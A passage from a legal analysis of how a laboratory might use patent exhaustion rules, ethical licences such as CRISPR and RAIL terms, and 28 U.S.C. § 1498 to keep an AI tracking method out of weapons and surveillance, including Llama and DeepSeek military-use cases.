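| The drone manufacturer bought them for farm drones, then sold its surplus | No |
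| Two dealers resold the drones, and the second broke a promise not to supply arms makers | No, although the dealer may owe money |
| The chipmaker leased them to a farm, which sold them without permission | Probably |
| The chipmaker sold them in Germany with the laboratory's permission, and the arms maker imported them | No |
| A German company with no connection to the laboratory made and sold them, and the arms maker imported them | Yes |

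Leasing looks like the best way to avoid exhaustion, because Roberts tied exhaustion to the moment when the owner gives up title to an item in exchange for payment, and a company that leases a chip keeps the title. If a farm sold a leased chip to an arms maker, the chipmaker could also demand it back as its own property, without relying on the patent. But *Lexmark* did not involve a lease, and courts look at what a transaction does as well as what the parties call it. In *Straus v. Victor* (1917), the Supreme Court rejected a gramophone company's claim that it kept the title to machines after receiving their full price. A court might well treat a chip leased for its whole working life in return for a single payment the same way. A genuine lease would require regular payments, records of where each chip was, and a way to recover a chip built into someone else's drone.

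Giving chips away would not preserve the laboratory's patent rights over them. In *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013), the Federal Circuit held that an authorised transfer exhausts patent rights even when the recipient pays nothing (Dorr, 2025, *Navigating Patent 'Exhaustion' In Component Sales*). If the laboratory donated tracking chips to a conservation charity, an arms maker that later bought them from the charity would be as free to use them as if the charity had paid for them.

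The outcome in the German examples depends on who authorised the first sale. In an 1890 case that Roberts discussed, a retailer bought lamp burners from a German manufacturer that had the right to make them under German law but no connection with the owners of the American patent. Because the American owners had sold nothing, they could stop the retailer from selling the burners in the United States. If the laboratory's own licensee sells the chips in Germany, the laboratory loses its American rights in them, even if it tries to reserve those rights.

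An arms maker might also set up a company that pretends to make crop-spraying drones and buy the chips through it. The outcome would then depend largely on how the laboratory defined the field. If the licence allowed sales only to companies that actually made farm drones, the sham buyer would fall outside it, even if the chipmaker acted honestly. If it allowed sales to any customer that signed a promise of agricultural use, the chipmaker would have complied, and the laboratory would have to sue over the broken promise or for fraud. The stricter wording suits the laboratory better, but it would make the chipmaker liable for its customers' lies. A chipmaker would probably refuse it or demand better terms.

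The laboratory could instead license a general-purpose chip that ran the tracker only after a customer installed separate software. Selling the bare chip would probably not exhaust the patent, because the chip would have many other uses and contain nothing inventive from the claim. But a carelessly worded licence could still protect the chipmaker's customers from an infringement claim. A federal judge in Delaware recently ruled against LiTL, which had sued HP, Dell and ASUSTeK over patents on a folding laptop. Expert Institute's *Implied License bars infringement* reports that all three were customers of a company licensed by LiTL. The judge held that the terms of that company's licence implied a licence for its customers too, and that the customers did not have to show that their products had no non-infringing use. The laboratory should therefore state in its licence that the chipmaker's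 customers receive no rights outside farming. This would not undo exhaustion, as LG discovered, but it would make a court less likely to find an implied licence.

A second patent offers another possible route. In Dorr's example, a company has one patent on an adhesive resin and another on a panel built with it. Selling the resin exhausts the resin patent but not necessarily the panel patent. The laboratory might similarly patent a complete system that uses the tracker's output to steer a drone into a moving target, and selling a tracking chip might not exhaust that patent. But the steering system would need an inventive feature of its own, because under *Quanta* a patent is exhausted when the product sold contains everything inventive and the buyer adds only standard parts. The laboratory would have to invent part of a weapon and publish instructions for building it, which few owners with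 moral objections to weapons would want to do.

### How much a licence can demand

A laboratory frustrated by exhaustion could refuse to license any company that sells weapons, even one that wanted the tracking method only for its farm machinery. The patent statute provides that refusing to license a patent is not patent misuse, a defence under which courts decline to enforce a patent while its owner is using it to control things it does not cover.

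The risk is greater if the laboratory grants a licence on condition that the company stops making weapons altogether. In *Ingevity Corporation v. BASF Corporation* (2026), the Federal Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's warning that a patent owner may not make a licence depend on the licensee's agreement to buy, use or sell, or not to buy, use or sell, an article outside the patent. A ban on selling rifles would restrict such an article and give an infringer an argument for misuse. The laboratory would avoid that argument if it banned only putting the tracker in weapons, because that restriction concerns its own invention.

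Antitrust law can also make a patent owner liable for tying a licence to the purchase of another product. Ingevity would license its patent only to customers who bought its carbon honeycombs, which the patent did not cover. WilmerHale (2026) explains that the patent statute protects some such arrangements when the tied product is a component specially made for the invention. The honeycombs had substantial other uses, so the protection did not apply, and in February 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld a judgment of $84.9 million against Ingevity. Crouch (2026), in *Ingevity's $85 Million Lesson*, notes that such cases had become uncommon after 2006, when the Supreme Court held that courts should not presume that a patent gives its owner market power. The laboratory faces less risk of liability because it sells nothing alongside its licences. Precedent also supports a simple field-of-use limit,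 which the Supreme Court upheld in 1938.

An owner that grants many licences may also lose the right to sue over a patent if it gives away too much control. In May 2026 the Federal Circuit narrowed when this happens and revived two lawsuits that lower courts had dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Owner Ability to Sue After Licensing Clarified on Appeal* (2026). That should reassure a laboratory that wants to license hospitals and farms widely and still sue arms makers.

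### Copies and retrained models

Exhaustion applies only to the item that the owner or its licensee sold. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Bowman v. Monsanto Co. et al* (2013). Monsanto had patented soybeans that survive a common weedkiller. Farmers who bought the seed agreed to plant it for one season and not to replant any of the harvest, but they could sell the harvest to a grain elevator, a business that stores and resells crops. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought ordinary beans from an elevator, planted them and sprayed the field with weedkiller. The surviving plants had Monsanto's trait, and he saved their seeds for the following year. He raised eight crops this way before Monsanto sued him.

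Bowman argued that the farmers' sales to the elevator had exhausted the patent and that planting was the normal use of a seed. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, agreed that he could eat the beans, resell them or feed them to animals, but held that he could not use them to make new ones, because Monsanto had received its reward only for the seeds it had sold. She reasoned that if buyers could copy an invention freely, a patent would protect it for a single sale instead of 20 years. Bowman also argued that the beans had copied themselves. Kagan rejected this "blame-the-bean defense" because Bowman had chosen, planted, sprayed and harvested them.

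For physical chips, *Bowman* gives the laboratory some protection. An arms maker that buys one farm drone may not copy the chip inside it, so it must find a lawfully sold chip for every weapon. This is a minor obstacle for a company that wants 500 drones but a serious one if it wants half a million. The chipmaker or drone manufacturer could also notice a bulk order and refuse it.

The position is less certain for software. Suppose a licensee sells the tracker as a program on a memory card, and an arms maker buys one card second-hand and installs the program on 500 drones. If the laboratory's patent claimed a storage device holding the program, the arms maker would have made 500 new devices, much as Bowman made new beans. The sample claim instead covers a method, which the arms maker would infringe by running the program. The sale of the card exhausted the laboratory's rights only in that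 card. By the reasoning in *Bowman*, the laboratory has received no reward for the 500 copies and could sue over their use.

But the Court expressly left open cases in which copying is a necessary but incidental step in using an item for another purpose. It cited a copyright rule that lets the owner of a copy of a program make another copy when that is an essential step in using the program. A computer copies a program into its working memory whenever it runs the program, and a court would probably treat that copy as incidental. The arms maker would struggle to argue that permanent installation on 500 aircraft is also incidental.

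Retraining is a harder case. An arms maker could buy a farm drone and retrain the encoder in its chip on thousands of pictures of tanks. Dorr notes that buyers may repair and modify a patented product, and the arms maker would say it had only modified its own chip. The laboratory would reply that the weights make the tracker work, so replacing them all creates a new tracker. The arms maker probably has the better argument as long as the new weights stay on the original chip, because the laboratory has already been paid for a chip that tracks objects. If the arms maker copied the new weights onto other hardware, its position would be close to Bowman's.

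It might instead use the tracker's outputs to train a separate model. Using the new model would infringe the patent if the model carried out every step of the claim, because the laboratory never authorised a sale of that model. If the model tracked objects in another way, the patent would not cover it. If the patent were on a training method, buying a finished model would probably give the buyer no right to repeat the patented training, because the buyer can use the model without training another.

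No court has decided how exhaustion applies to copied, retrained or imitated models. Developers rarely sell models outright. They usually license copies, so a court may find that no sale took place and their rights are not exhausted. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the best-known copyright case on this point, a federal appeals court held that a man who bought used copies of a design program could not lawfully resell them, because the software company had licensed the copies to their first users and never sold them (discussed in Contreras 2022, *First Sale and Exhaustion*, a chapter of a licensing textbook). Under *Lexmark*, exhaustion depends on giving up title, so the same reasoning might protect a patent owner who licenses copies of a model. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on this point, and a judge might treat a model download as an ordinary sale. A laboratory that keeps the model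 on its own servers avoids the question because it hands over no copy.

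## Licences that forbid weapons and surveillance

Supporters of ethical limits in licences often cite the Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard. It holds patents on using CRISPR, a DNA-editing tool, in the cells of plants, animals and people, and has licensed them to many companies while refusing to permit uses it considers harmful. AI developers have since banned weapons and surveillance uses in licences for code and models, but these developers rely on weaker rights and their users have more alternatives.

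### What the Broad Institute barred

In 2016 the Broad licensed its patents to the seed company Monsanto for use in farming. According to *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017), Monsanto may not create gene drives, which spread an altered gene quickly through a population, or "terminator" seeds, which force farmers to buy new seed every year. It also may not do research aimed at selling tobacco products. The Broad drew these limits narrowly. Licensees could still study tobacco as a model plant and use it to manufacture other products, according to Rozen's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*.

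A 2014 licence gave Editas Medicine exclusive rights for treating human disease. Guerrini and colleagues report that Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or reproductive cells, and not to alter animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people. Editas Medicine's *License Agreement* (2016) grants the exclusive rights "solely for use in the Field", and excludes transplant organs and livestock from that field. Such a limit can keep everyone out of a use or reserve it for another licensee. The limit on organs may have been commercial as well as ethical. In 2015 George Church, a Harvard geneticist whose patents the agreement covers, co-founded a company to develop pig organs for human patients.

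The Broad could impose terms because companies needed its patents. As *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021) points out, much of the work with the main version of CRISPR could lead to a lawsuit if done without a licence. A single owner could also act without waiting for legislators or other scientists to agree.

A group led by the University of California has long contested the Broad's ownership. In March 2026 the patent office's appeal board again found that the Broad's researchers first invented the use of CRISPR-Cas9 in eukaryotic cells, the kind found in plants and animals (IPWatchdog's *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case* (2026)). Two related disputes are still paused, and final ownership could take several more years to settle, according to WSGR's *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (2026).

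However, the rivals have restricted some of the same uses. Caribou, which licenses the California group's patents, restricts gene drives and changes to the human germline in its research licence. When the Broad and the seed company DuPont Pioneer began to license their patents jointly, they kept the Broad's limits on farming uses, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*. A company that wanted to sell gene drives could not easily get permission from a competing owner.

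No owner is known to have enforced any of these limits in court. Sherkow argued in *Controlling CRISPR Through Law* (2019) that the threat of an infringement suit can deter unethical uses, but gave no example of such a suit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, a use that the Broad Institute refuses to license. The Chinese authorities punished him, but patent law played no visible part.

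There may have been no lawsuits because licensees have obeyed the limits, but obeying has required them to give up little. Rozen noted that no company had ever commercially deployed sterile seeds, and that federal agencies already oversaw many of the restricted uses. An arms maker, by contrast, would have to give up its main business under a ban on weapons. The Broad's terms also do little to restrict the state. According to the Broad Institute's *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*, government agencies need no written licence for internal research, and the terms do not exclude military laboratories from this permission.

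Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist who helped develop gene drives, planned to enforce his patents only against researchers who did not disclose their plans and the safety issues those plans raised. A similar licence for the laboratory's tracking method could require police forces to publish how they use it. This requirement would be easier to accept than a ban, but it would permit some of the surveillance that the laboratory opposes.

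### Bans in code and model licences

A behavioural-use licence is a software or model licence that lists forbidden uses. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued that such licences could turn ethical guidelines into legally enforceable conditions. The RAIL Initiative publishes examples called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). The Corporate Accountability Lab, a human rights organisation, launched the Hippocratic License 3.0, which lets developers select modules on subjects such as mass surveillance. In *Civil Software Licenses*, Jaeger and Geiger of the University of Tübingen drafted a shorter clause aimed at weapons and the institutions that use them. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have banned military use in the terms for their models.

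| Licence | Operative words |
|---|---|
| RAIL sample licences | Bar a list of uses, "e.g. in surveillance and crime prediction" |
| Hippocratic License 3.0, surveillance module | Bars a government agency or multinational that "participates in mass surveillance programs" |
| Hippocratic License 3.0, military module | Bars an entity that "conducts military activities" |
| Civil licences | The work "may not be used in or built into weapons" |
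| Meta's use policy for Llama | Bars uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" |
| DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model (December 2024) | Bars use "for military use in any way" |

Some of these terms restrict how the software is used, and others restrict who may use it. The Hippocratic military module covers representatives, affiliates and attorneys of any entity that conducts military activities, so a law firm that represents an army could not use the software to schedule its own meetings. This breadth makes breaches easier to identify, because the developer does not need to know how the software was used, but it also excludes many users who have nothing to do with fighting.

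The civil licences combine the two approaches by banning weapons and barring use by bodies "legally authorized to initiate force against persons", which include armies, police forces, intelligence services and some private security companies. Jaeger and Geiger wanted to cover equipment such as a surveillance drone that finds targets but carries no weapon. A company that builds warships could still use the software in its smartphones. A university with army funding could use it for general research on object detection, but the army could not use the resulting software. Anyone who modifies the software must pass the clause on.

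Jaeger and Geiger argue that developers could sue defence contractors, which build most weapons and do not necessarily share an army's immunity, though section 1498 often protects contractors working for the US government. They also suggest that a developer could offer contractors a separate paid licence. A contractor who ignored the ban would then cause the developer a financial loss, which would help the developer claim damages. But selling permission would also make an injunction harder to get, because the developer would need to argue that money could not compensate for a breach.

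Use of these licences grew quickly at first. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, RAIL licences covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022 and 24%, or 41,700, in January 2024, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). The popularity of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which carried such a licence, explains part of the increase. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads, behind ordinary open-source and Creative Commons licences.

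In a later count, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that 12.1% of almost 650,000 models with licences had RAIL licences and 61.5% had open-source licences. If the two counts are comparable, the number of models with RAIL licences nearly doubled while their share halved. The study also examined 308 licences that developers had made with an online tool. Developers chose clauses about death and bodily harm least often, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing either.

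*Can Open Source Licenses Help Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons?* (Lin and Moon, 2021) examines whether a licence forbidding use in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, could hinder the development of such weapons. Lin and Moon looked at how programmers had received three earlier ethical licences. The Do No Harm License never reached a stable version, and only small projects adopted the Anti-996 License, a protest against long working hours in China. About 20 projects listed themselves as using the Hippocratic License. Lin and Moon concluded that a licence against autonomous weapons would need precise wording, credible confirmation that courts would enforce it, and broad support from open-source developers. They considered that support the hardest to obtain.

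Many open-source developers object to such restrictions on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept a licence that excludes people, groups or fields of work. Its guidance states that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Developers also have a practical objection, because they build software from many components and cannot combine those whose licences conflict. Code under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence, is incompatible with the civil clause.

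Jaeger and Geiger reply that licence writers should also consider the freedom of people on whom others use the software. They add that the law already stops most evil uses, so a developer only needs to prohibit the harmful uses that remain lawful. They answer the moral objection better than the practical one. If the laboratory releases its tracking code with a weapons ban, civilian programmers may choose an unrestricted tracker to avoid legal trouble, and an arms maker could choose it too. No AI developer has as much control over its field as the Broad had over CRISPR. Among language models, Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi have all had prominent releases without behavioural restrictions.

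### Condition and covenant

A developer who finds a forbidden use must still show what kind of wrong it is. A condition limits the permission itself, so a breach is copyright infringement. A covenant is a promise, so a breach is only a breach of contract. The laboratory could write its ban either way:

> You may copy and modify this program, provided that you do not do so for use in a weapon.

> You may copy and modify this program. You agree not to use it in a weapon.

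If a court treats the ban as a condition, a missile company that copies the program infringes copyright. The laboratory could ask for an injunction and, if it had registered the copyright in time, could claim up to $150,000 in damages for wilful infringement without proving any loss. It could also sue anyone who copied the program after receiving it from the missile company, even if they never saw the licence. If the court treats the ban as a covenant, the laboratory can usually recover only its financial loss, and only from someone who accepted the terms.

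*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) showed that an open-source developer can enforce the conditions of a licence. Robert Jacobsen, a physics professor, ran a project offering free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied parts of it into a commercial product without the credits and notices that the licence required. A trial judge refused an injunction because he regarded these requirements as promises rather than conditions. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and those words create a condition under California law. The court also recognised that a developer who charges nothing can have an economic interest in the terms, such as a growing reputation.

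After Jacobsen won on appeal, the trial judge again refused a preliminary injunction, which would have ordered Katzer to stop immediately, because Jacobsen had not proved irreparable harm. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction. Jacobsen's conditions also differed from a weapons ban because they concerned how people copied and distributed his code, not what they did with it afterwards.

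*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is much less helpful to the laboratory. Blizzard runs the online game World of Warcraft, and its terms banned bots, programs that play the game for the user. MDY sold such a bot. Blizzard argued that players who used it exceeded their licence and so infringed copyright whenever their computers copied the game into memory, and that MDY was liable for helping them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the ban on bots was only a covenant. It also held that, however a licence is worded, a breach is infringement only if it exceeds the licence in a way that involves one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

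A weapons ban looks much like the ban on bots. A computer copies a tracking program into memory in the same way whether the program tracks geese or tanks, and the laboratory objects to the use on tanks. A judge who followed *MDY* could therefore treat even the first sample clause as a covenant. The laboratory would have a better argument if the missile company had modified the program for a weapon or distributed it inside one, because adapting and distributing are exclusive rights. A licence that gave armed forces no permission to copy the program might also support a copyright claim, because every copy they made would be unlicensed.

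A patent owner's exclusive rights include use of the invention, whereas American copyright law gives no general right over the use of a program. A developer who wants to control use can therefore write a stronger licence with a patent, if they can obtain one, than with copyright in the code.

Meta's licence for Llama requires users to follow its use policy and allows Meta to end the licence if they don't. This gives Meta a way around *MDY*, because a user who kept copying the model after the licence ended would be doing so without permission. But the argument works only if Meta owns a copyright in the model.

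### Henderson and Lemley's case against enforcement

Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers can enforce most restrictions on AI models. If they are right that copyright largely does not cover a model's weights, drafting licence conditions carefully achieves little. Copyright may still protect the code released with a model, but that would not stop an army whose engineers ran the weights with their own code.

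Henderson and Lemley warn that federal copyright law may override a contract too, because it displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a contract claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, against Google for copying its transcriptions. A developer who used a contract to stop people from copying uncopyrightable weights might lose for the same reason.

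Weapons bans are less exposed to this argument. Genius complained about copying, whereas the laboratory would complain about targeting, and copyright gives it no right over targeting. So the reasoning in *MDY* that makes the ban difficult to enforce under copyright also makes it easier to defend as a contract. Henderson and Lemley themselves think bans on harmful uses have better prospects than bans on using a model to build a competitor.

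A contract claim also requires a user who accepted the terms. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they studied, and note that American courts treat such terms as contracts. They cite Lemley, who reported in 2006 that every court to consider the question had enforced terms that users accepted by clicking "I agree". An arms maker that downloads the weights from another website may never be asked to accept the terms.

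Henderson and Lemley find that two other federal laws are of little help. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but someone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine without accessing anyone else's. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but openly published weights usually have no lock. Both laws are more useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Such a company can also suspend a customer's account.

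Henderson and Lemley take the lack of lawsuits as a sign that developers doubt their own terms. Another possible explanation is that developers don't know about many breaches, since McDuff and colleagues reported in 2025 that tools for tracking whether users obey these licences were "severely lacking". Terms can also influence people without a lawsuit. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that even void terms discourage people from acting. A weapons ban might deter a cautious company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, though probably not a foreign army.

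Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. Legislation would have democratic authority and would bind people who had never accepted a licence. But it would not help the laboratory stop uses that governments want to keep. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Llama and DeepSeek in military use

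On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, from an early version of Meta's Llama. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had adapted the model to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta responded that any Chinese military use of its models was unauthorised and violated its policy.

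The researchers had described their work in a published paper, so Meta did not have to find the breach itself. They had also modified the model, which would give Meta a better copyright argument than mere use if Llama's weights are copyrightable. Yet there is no public record of a lawsuit. An American court would have had little power over researchers in China, and Meta would have had trouble proving a loss because it had given the model away. Ending the licence would not have removed the files from the researchers' computers.

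Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Scale AI was adapting the model to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta soon extended the exception to agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to further allies in Europe and Asia. Meta kept the general ban in its policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025.

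Meta was free to do this because an owner can always permit what its licence forbids. *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021) had warned that private limits on CRISPR "could rapidly reverse themselves" for this reason. The Hippocratic License partly guards against this by letting victims of abuses sue a licensee themselves, so enforcement does not depend on the developer. But the developer can still offer the same software to an army under another licence.

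DeepSeek dropped its ban on military use for newer models. It released V3 with the ban, but a month later, in January 2025, it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction. It also used the MIT licence for the main models that followed that year. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related organisations. In October Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could drive itself on combat-support missions.

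Such reports often don't identify the model. If the vehicle uses R1, Norinco has broken no military-use term. If it uses the original V3, Norinco may have breached the licence, but only DeepSeek could enforce it, and disputes under it go to a court in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city. As of late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a military-use ban in a model licence.

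## Use by the United States government under 28 U.S.C. § 1498

Even with a valid patent and correctly drafted licences, the laboratory might be unable to keep its tracking method out of an American military drone. Section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code deals with government use, which means that a state, or someone acting on its behalf, uses an invention without the owner's permission but in return for payment. Where the section applies, the owner can claim money from the United States but can't stop the use.

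### What the statute provides

Subsection (a) applies when a patented invention is used or made "by or for the United States" without a licence. The owner must then sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government without a jury. The owner can recover "reasonable and entire compensation" for the use.

A second paragraph extends this rule to private companies. Use by a contractor, a subcontractor or anyone else counts as use for the United States if it is "for the Government and with the authorization or consent of the Government". Authorization and consent means that the government agrees to let a contractor use patented inventions and takes on the contractor's liability. A small firm that writes tracking software for a drone maker gets the same protection as the drone maker.

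In these cases, unlike in an ordinary patent suit, the owner cannot get an injunction and has no direct claim against a contractor that infringes with the government's authorization or consent. These limits appear in *27.201-1 General* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, part of the purchasing rules for federal agencies.

| | Suit against a private infringer | Claim under § 1498(a) |
|---|---|---|
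| Defendant | The company | The United States |
| Court | Federal district court, with a jury if either side wants one | Court of Federal Claims, with no jury |
| Order to stop | Possible under the four-part *eBay* test | None |
| Damages | Up to three times the owner's loss | Compensation only |
| Owner's legal fees | Only in exceptional cases | Available to independent inventors, nonprofits and owners with up to 500 employees, unless the government's position was substantially justified |

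The statute makes no exception for an owner with moral objections. It doesn't require an emergency, an offer to buy a licence, or notice to the owner, so the laboratory might learn of the use years later or never. It gives no right to compensation for an invention that a federal employee made as part of official research duties or with government facilities, even if someone else now owns the patent. It also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

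### Field guns and destroyers

Section 1498 grew out of disputes over weapons. Before 1910, a patent owner could not sue the United States for infringement without showing an implied contract to pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026). That year, Congress passed an Act that let owners claim compensation. The German arms maker Krupp had already sued General William Crozier, the US Army's chief of ordnance, for an injunction to stop him from making field guns and gun carriages that it said infringed its patents. In *Crozier v. Krupp* (1912), the Supreme Court held that Krupp had to seek compensation under the new Act instead. The Court compared the Act to eminent domain, the power by which a state takes private land for a road and pays the owner.

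The 1910 Act covered only use "by the United States", so patent owners could still sue contractors. In *Cramp v. Curtis* (1918), the owner of patents on ship turbines sued a shipyard that was building destroyers for the Navy, and the Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect the shipyard. The United States was then fighting in the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt, the acting secretary of the Navy, warned Congress that contractors were hesitant to build equipment that could expose them to expensive lawsuits (Rowles 2026, *The Pentagon Wants Dual-Use Innovation. Patent Law Might Punish It*). Within four months of the decision, Congress amended the Act to cover use "for the United States" as well.

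In *Richmond Screw Anchor v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court said the amendment was meant "to relieve the contractor entirely from liability of every kind" for infringing patents while manufacturing for the government. Congress added the paragraph on contractors and subcontractors in 1942 to remove any remaining doubt.

Congress extended the law to contractors so that patent owners could not hold up warships, which makes it hard for the laboratory to argue that § 1498 should not apply when a patent owner objects to weapons. The Federal Circuit has also read the section broadly. In *TVI Energy v. Blane* (1986), it protected a company that had only demonstrated its thermal targets while bidding for a contract. The court reasoned that Congress wanted the government to be free to buy what it wished, regardless of possible infringement.

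### Authorization or consent

A contractor that wants immunity must prove that the government authorised or consented to its use of the invention, and that the use was for the government. It usually proves consent by pointing to a clause in its contract.

The standard clause, 52.227-1 in the purchasing regulations, covers patented inventions built into an article that the government accepts. It also covers methods that a contractor must use to follow the contract's specifications or an official's written instructions. Agencies use a broader version, Alternate I, mainly in research contracts. It covers "all use and manufacture" of any patented invention in performing the contract.

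Either version would protect a company that delivered drones with the tracking method built into their chips. But a contractor might train its model in its own offices using the laboratory's patented training method, even though the contract allowed it to use another. The standard clause would probably not cover that choice, so the laboratory could sue the contractor, whereas Alternate I would cover it.

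However, the government can try to supply missing consent after a lawsuit begins. In the litigation over Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, a judge noted early on that the government had not filed a statement consenting to the alleged infringement. The Department of Justice later filed one and argued that it should settle any doubt. A legal duty or an official instruction can also imply consent, so the laboratory can't assume that a contractor is exposed to liability just because its contract lacks the clause.

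Patent owners have had little success attacking the contract itself. In its suit against Moderna, Arbutus Biopharma argued that Moderna had obtained its contract by fraud and that the government's consent was therefore void. The judge noted that Arbutus had cited no binding case that allowed such a challenge. In *Arlton v. AeroVironment* (2026), two inventors claimed that AeroVironment's Ingenuity helicopter, which NASA flew on Mars, infringed their patent on a rotary-wing vehicle. They argued that the government should have awarded them the contract under a programme for small businesses. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* reports that the Federal Circuit was not persuaded and upheld AeroVironment's immunity, which also covered a copy built for use on Earth.

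AeroVironment did all the disputed work under federal research contracts for small businesses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Clarifies Patent-Risk Boundaries in Government-Sponsored R&D* (2026). A start-up that uses the tracking method to develop a prototype for the Air Force could therefore be immune long before the Air Force buys any drones.

### "For the Government"

The Federal Circuit has interpreted "for the Government" to mean for the government's benefit. The benefit must be more than incidental, but others may benefit too, and the government doesn't have to be a party to any contract. In *Advanced Software v. Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis* (2009), regional Federal Reserve Banks used a patented method to detect fraudulent Treasury cheques. The Treasury had not signed the contract for the software and did not run it. The court still held that the use was for the government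 because it helped prevent fraud on the Treasury and saved the Treasury money on investigations.

Courts have hardly examined this requirement when a contractor is performing a government contract. In *Sevenson v. Shaw* (2007), the Army Corps of Engineers had hired a company to treat hazardous waste. The Federal Circuit considered it enough that the government had requested and received the service.

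Official approval alone does not make an activity "for the Government". In an earlier case that the Federal Circuit discussed in *Sevenson*, an oil company leased offshore drilling rights from the government, paid a 12.5% royalty and needed government approval for its method of installing a platform. The drilling was still the company's own business. Similarly, a private security company would not become immune by getting federal permission to fly drones that use the tracking method.

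### Boarding passes and passports

Two cases about airports show how these rules apply to surveillance. In *Astornet v. BAE* (2015), Astornet, which had rights in a patent on airport access control, sued three businesses over scanners for checking boarding passes and identity documents. The businesses had contracts to supply the scanners to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens air passengers. Astornet alleged that the TSA infringed the patent by using the scanners, and that the suppliers were liable for indirect infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe.

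The Federal Circuit held that § 1498 barred the claims against the suppliers. If an owner can sue only the United States over an agency's use, it can't avoid that limit by suing the company that sold the equipment. Otherwise, the court reasoned, many government contractors would face direct liability and possibly injunctions. So if the TSA used the laboratory's method to follow travellers through a terminal, the laboratory could not stop the agency or its camera supplier.

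*IRIS v. Japan Airlines* (2014) went further because the airline had no contract to supply the government. IRIS owned a patent on a method of making a secure identity document containing a computer chip. It claimed that Japan Airlines infringed the patent by processing passengers' electronic passports at American airports. Federal law required the airline to examine passports, and it could not comply without doing what IRIS claimed was infringement.

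The Federal Circuit treated that legal duty as the government's authorization and consent. It also held that the checks were for the government, because they helped detect false passports and improved border security. IRIS could seek compensation only from the United States.

Congress or a federal agency could therefore extend immunity to private surveillance by requiring it. If a law required airlines to track every passenger from the entrance to the gate, and the laboratory's method was the only way to do so, an airline would be in much the same position as Japan Airlines in *IRIS*. A shopping centre that chose to track its customers with the same method would have no immunity. The outcome would be less clear if the law required tracking but let airlines choose another method, since Japan Airlines had no such choice.

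### The Moderna vaccine

A vaccine patent case now before the Federal Circuit will determine how far "for the Government" extends when an agency buys a product and gives it to the public. Arbutus and its licensee Genevant have patents on lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that carry genetic material into cells. They sued Moderna in 2022, alleging that its COVID-19 vaccine infringed those patents.

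The US Army had agreed in August 2020 to buy the vaccine under Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna sold 500,001,540 doses under the contract for about $8.2 billion, according to the court opinion reprinted in Arbutus Biopharma's *Form 8-K* (2026). The contract included both the standard consent clause and Alternate I. Noonan reports that by the time of the appeal, the two sides agreed that the government had given its authorization and consent, and disputed only whether the doses were for the government.

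On 2 February 2026, Judge Joshua Wolson ruled that most of them were not. In his view, the government itself had to be the intended recipient of the product, "as opposed to the public that the Government represents". He relied heavily on *Larson v. United States* (1992), in which the claims court refused to award compensation for patented splints and casts that healthcare providers had used under Medicare and similar programmes. The court reasoned that medical care benefits the patient and not the government, as IPWatchdog's *Judge Wolson Issues Key Summary Judgment Ruling on Eve of Trial* (2026) explains.

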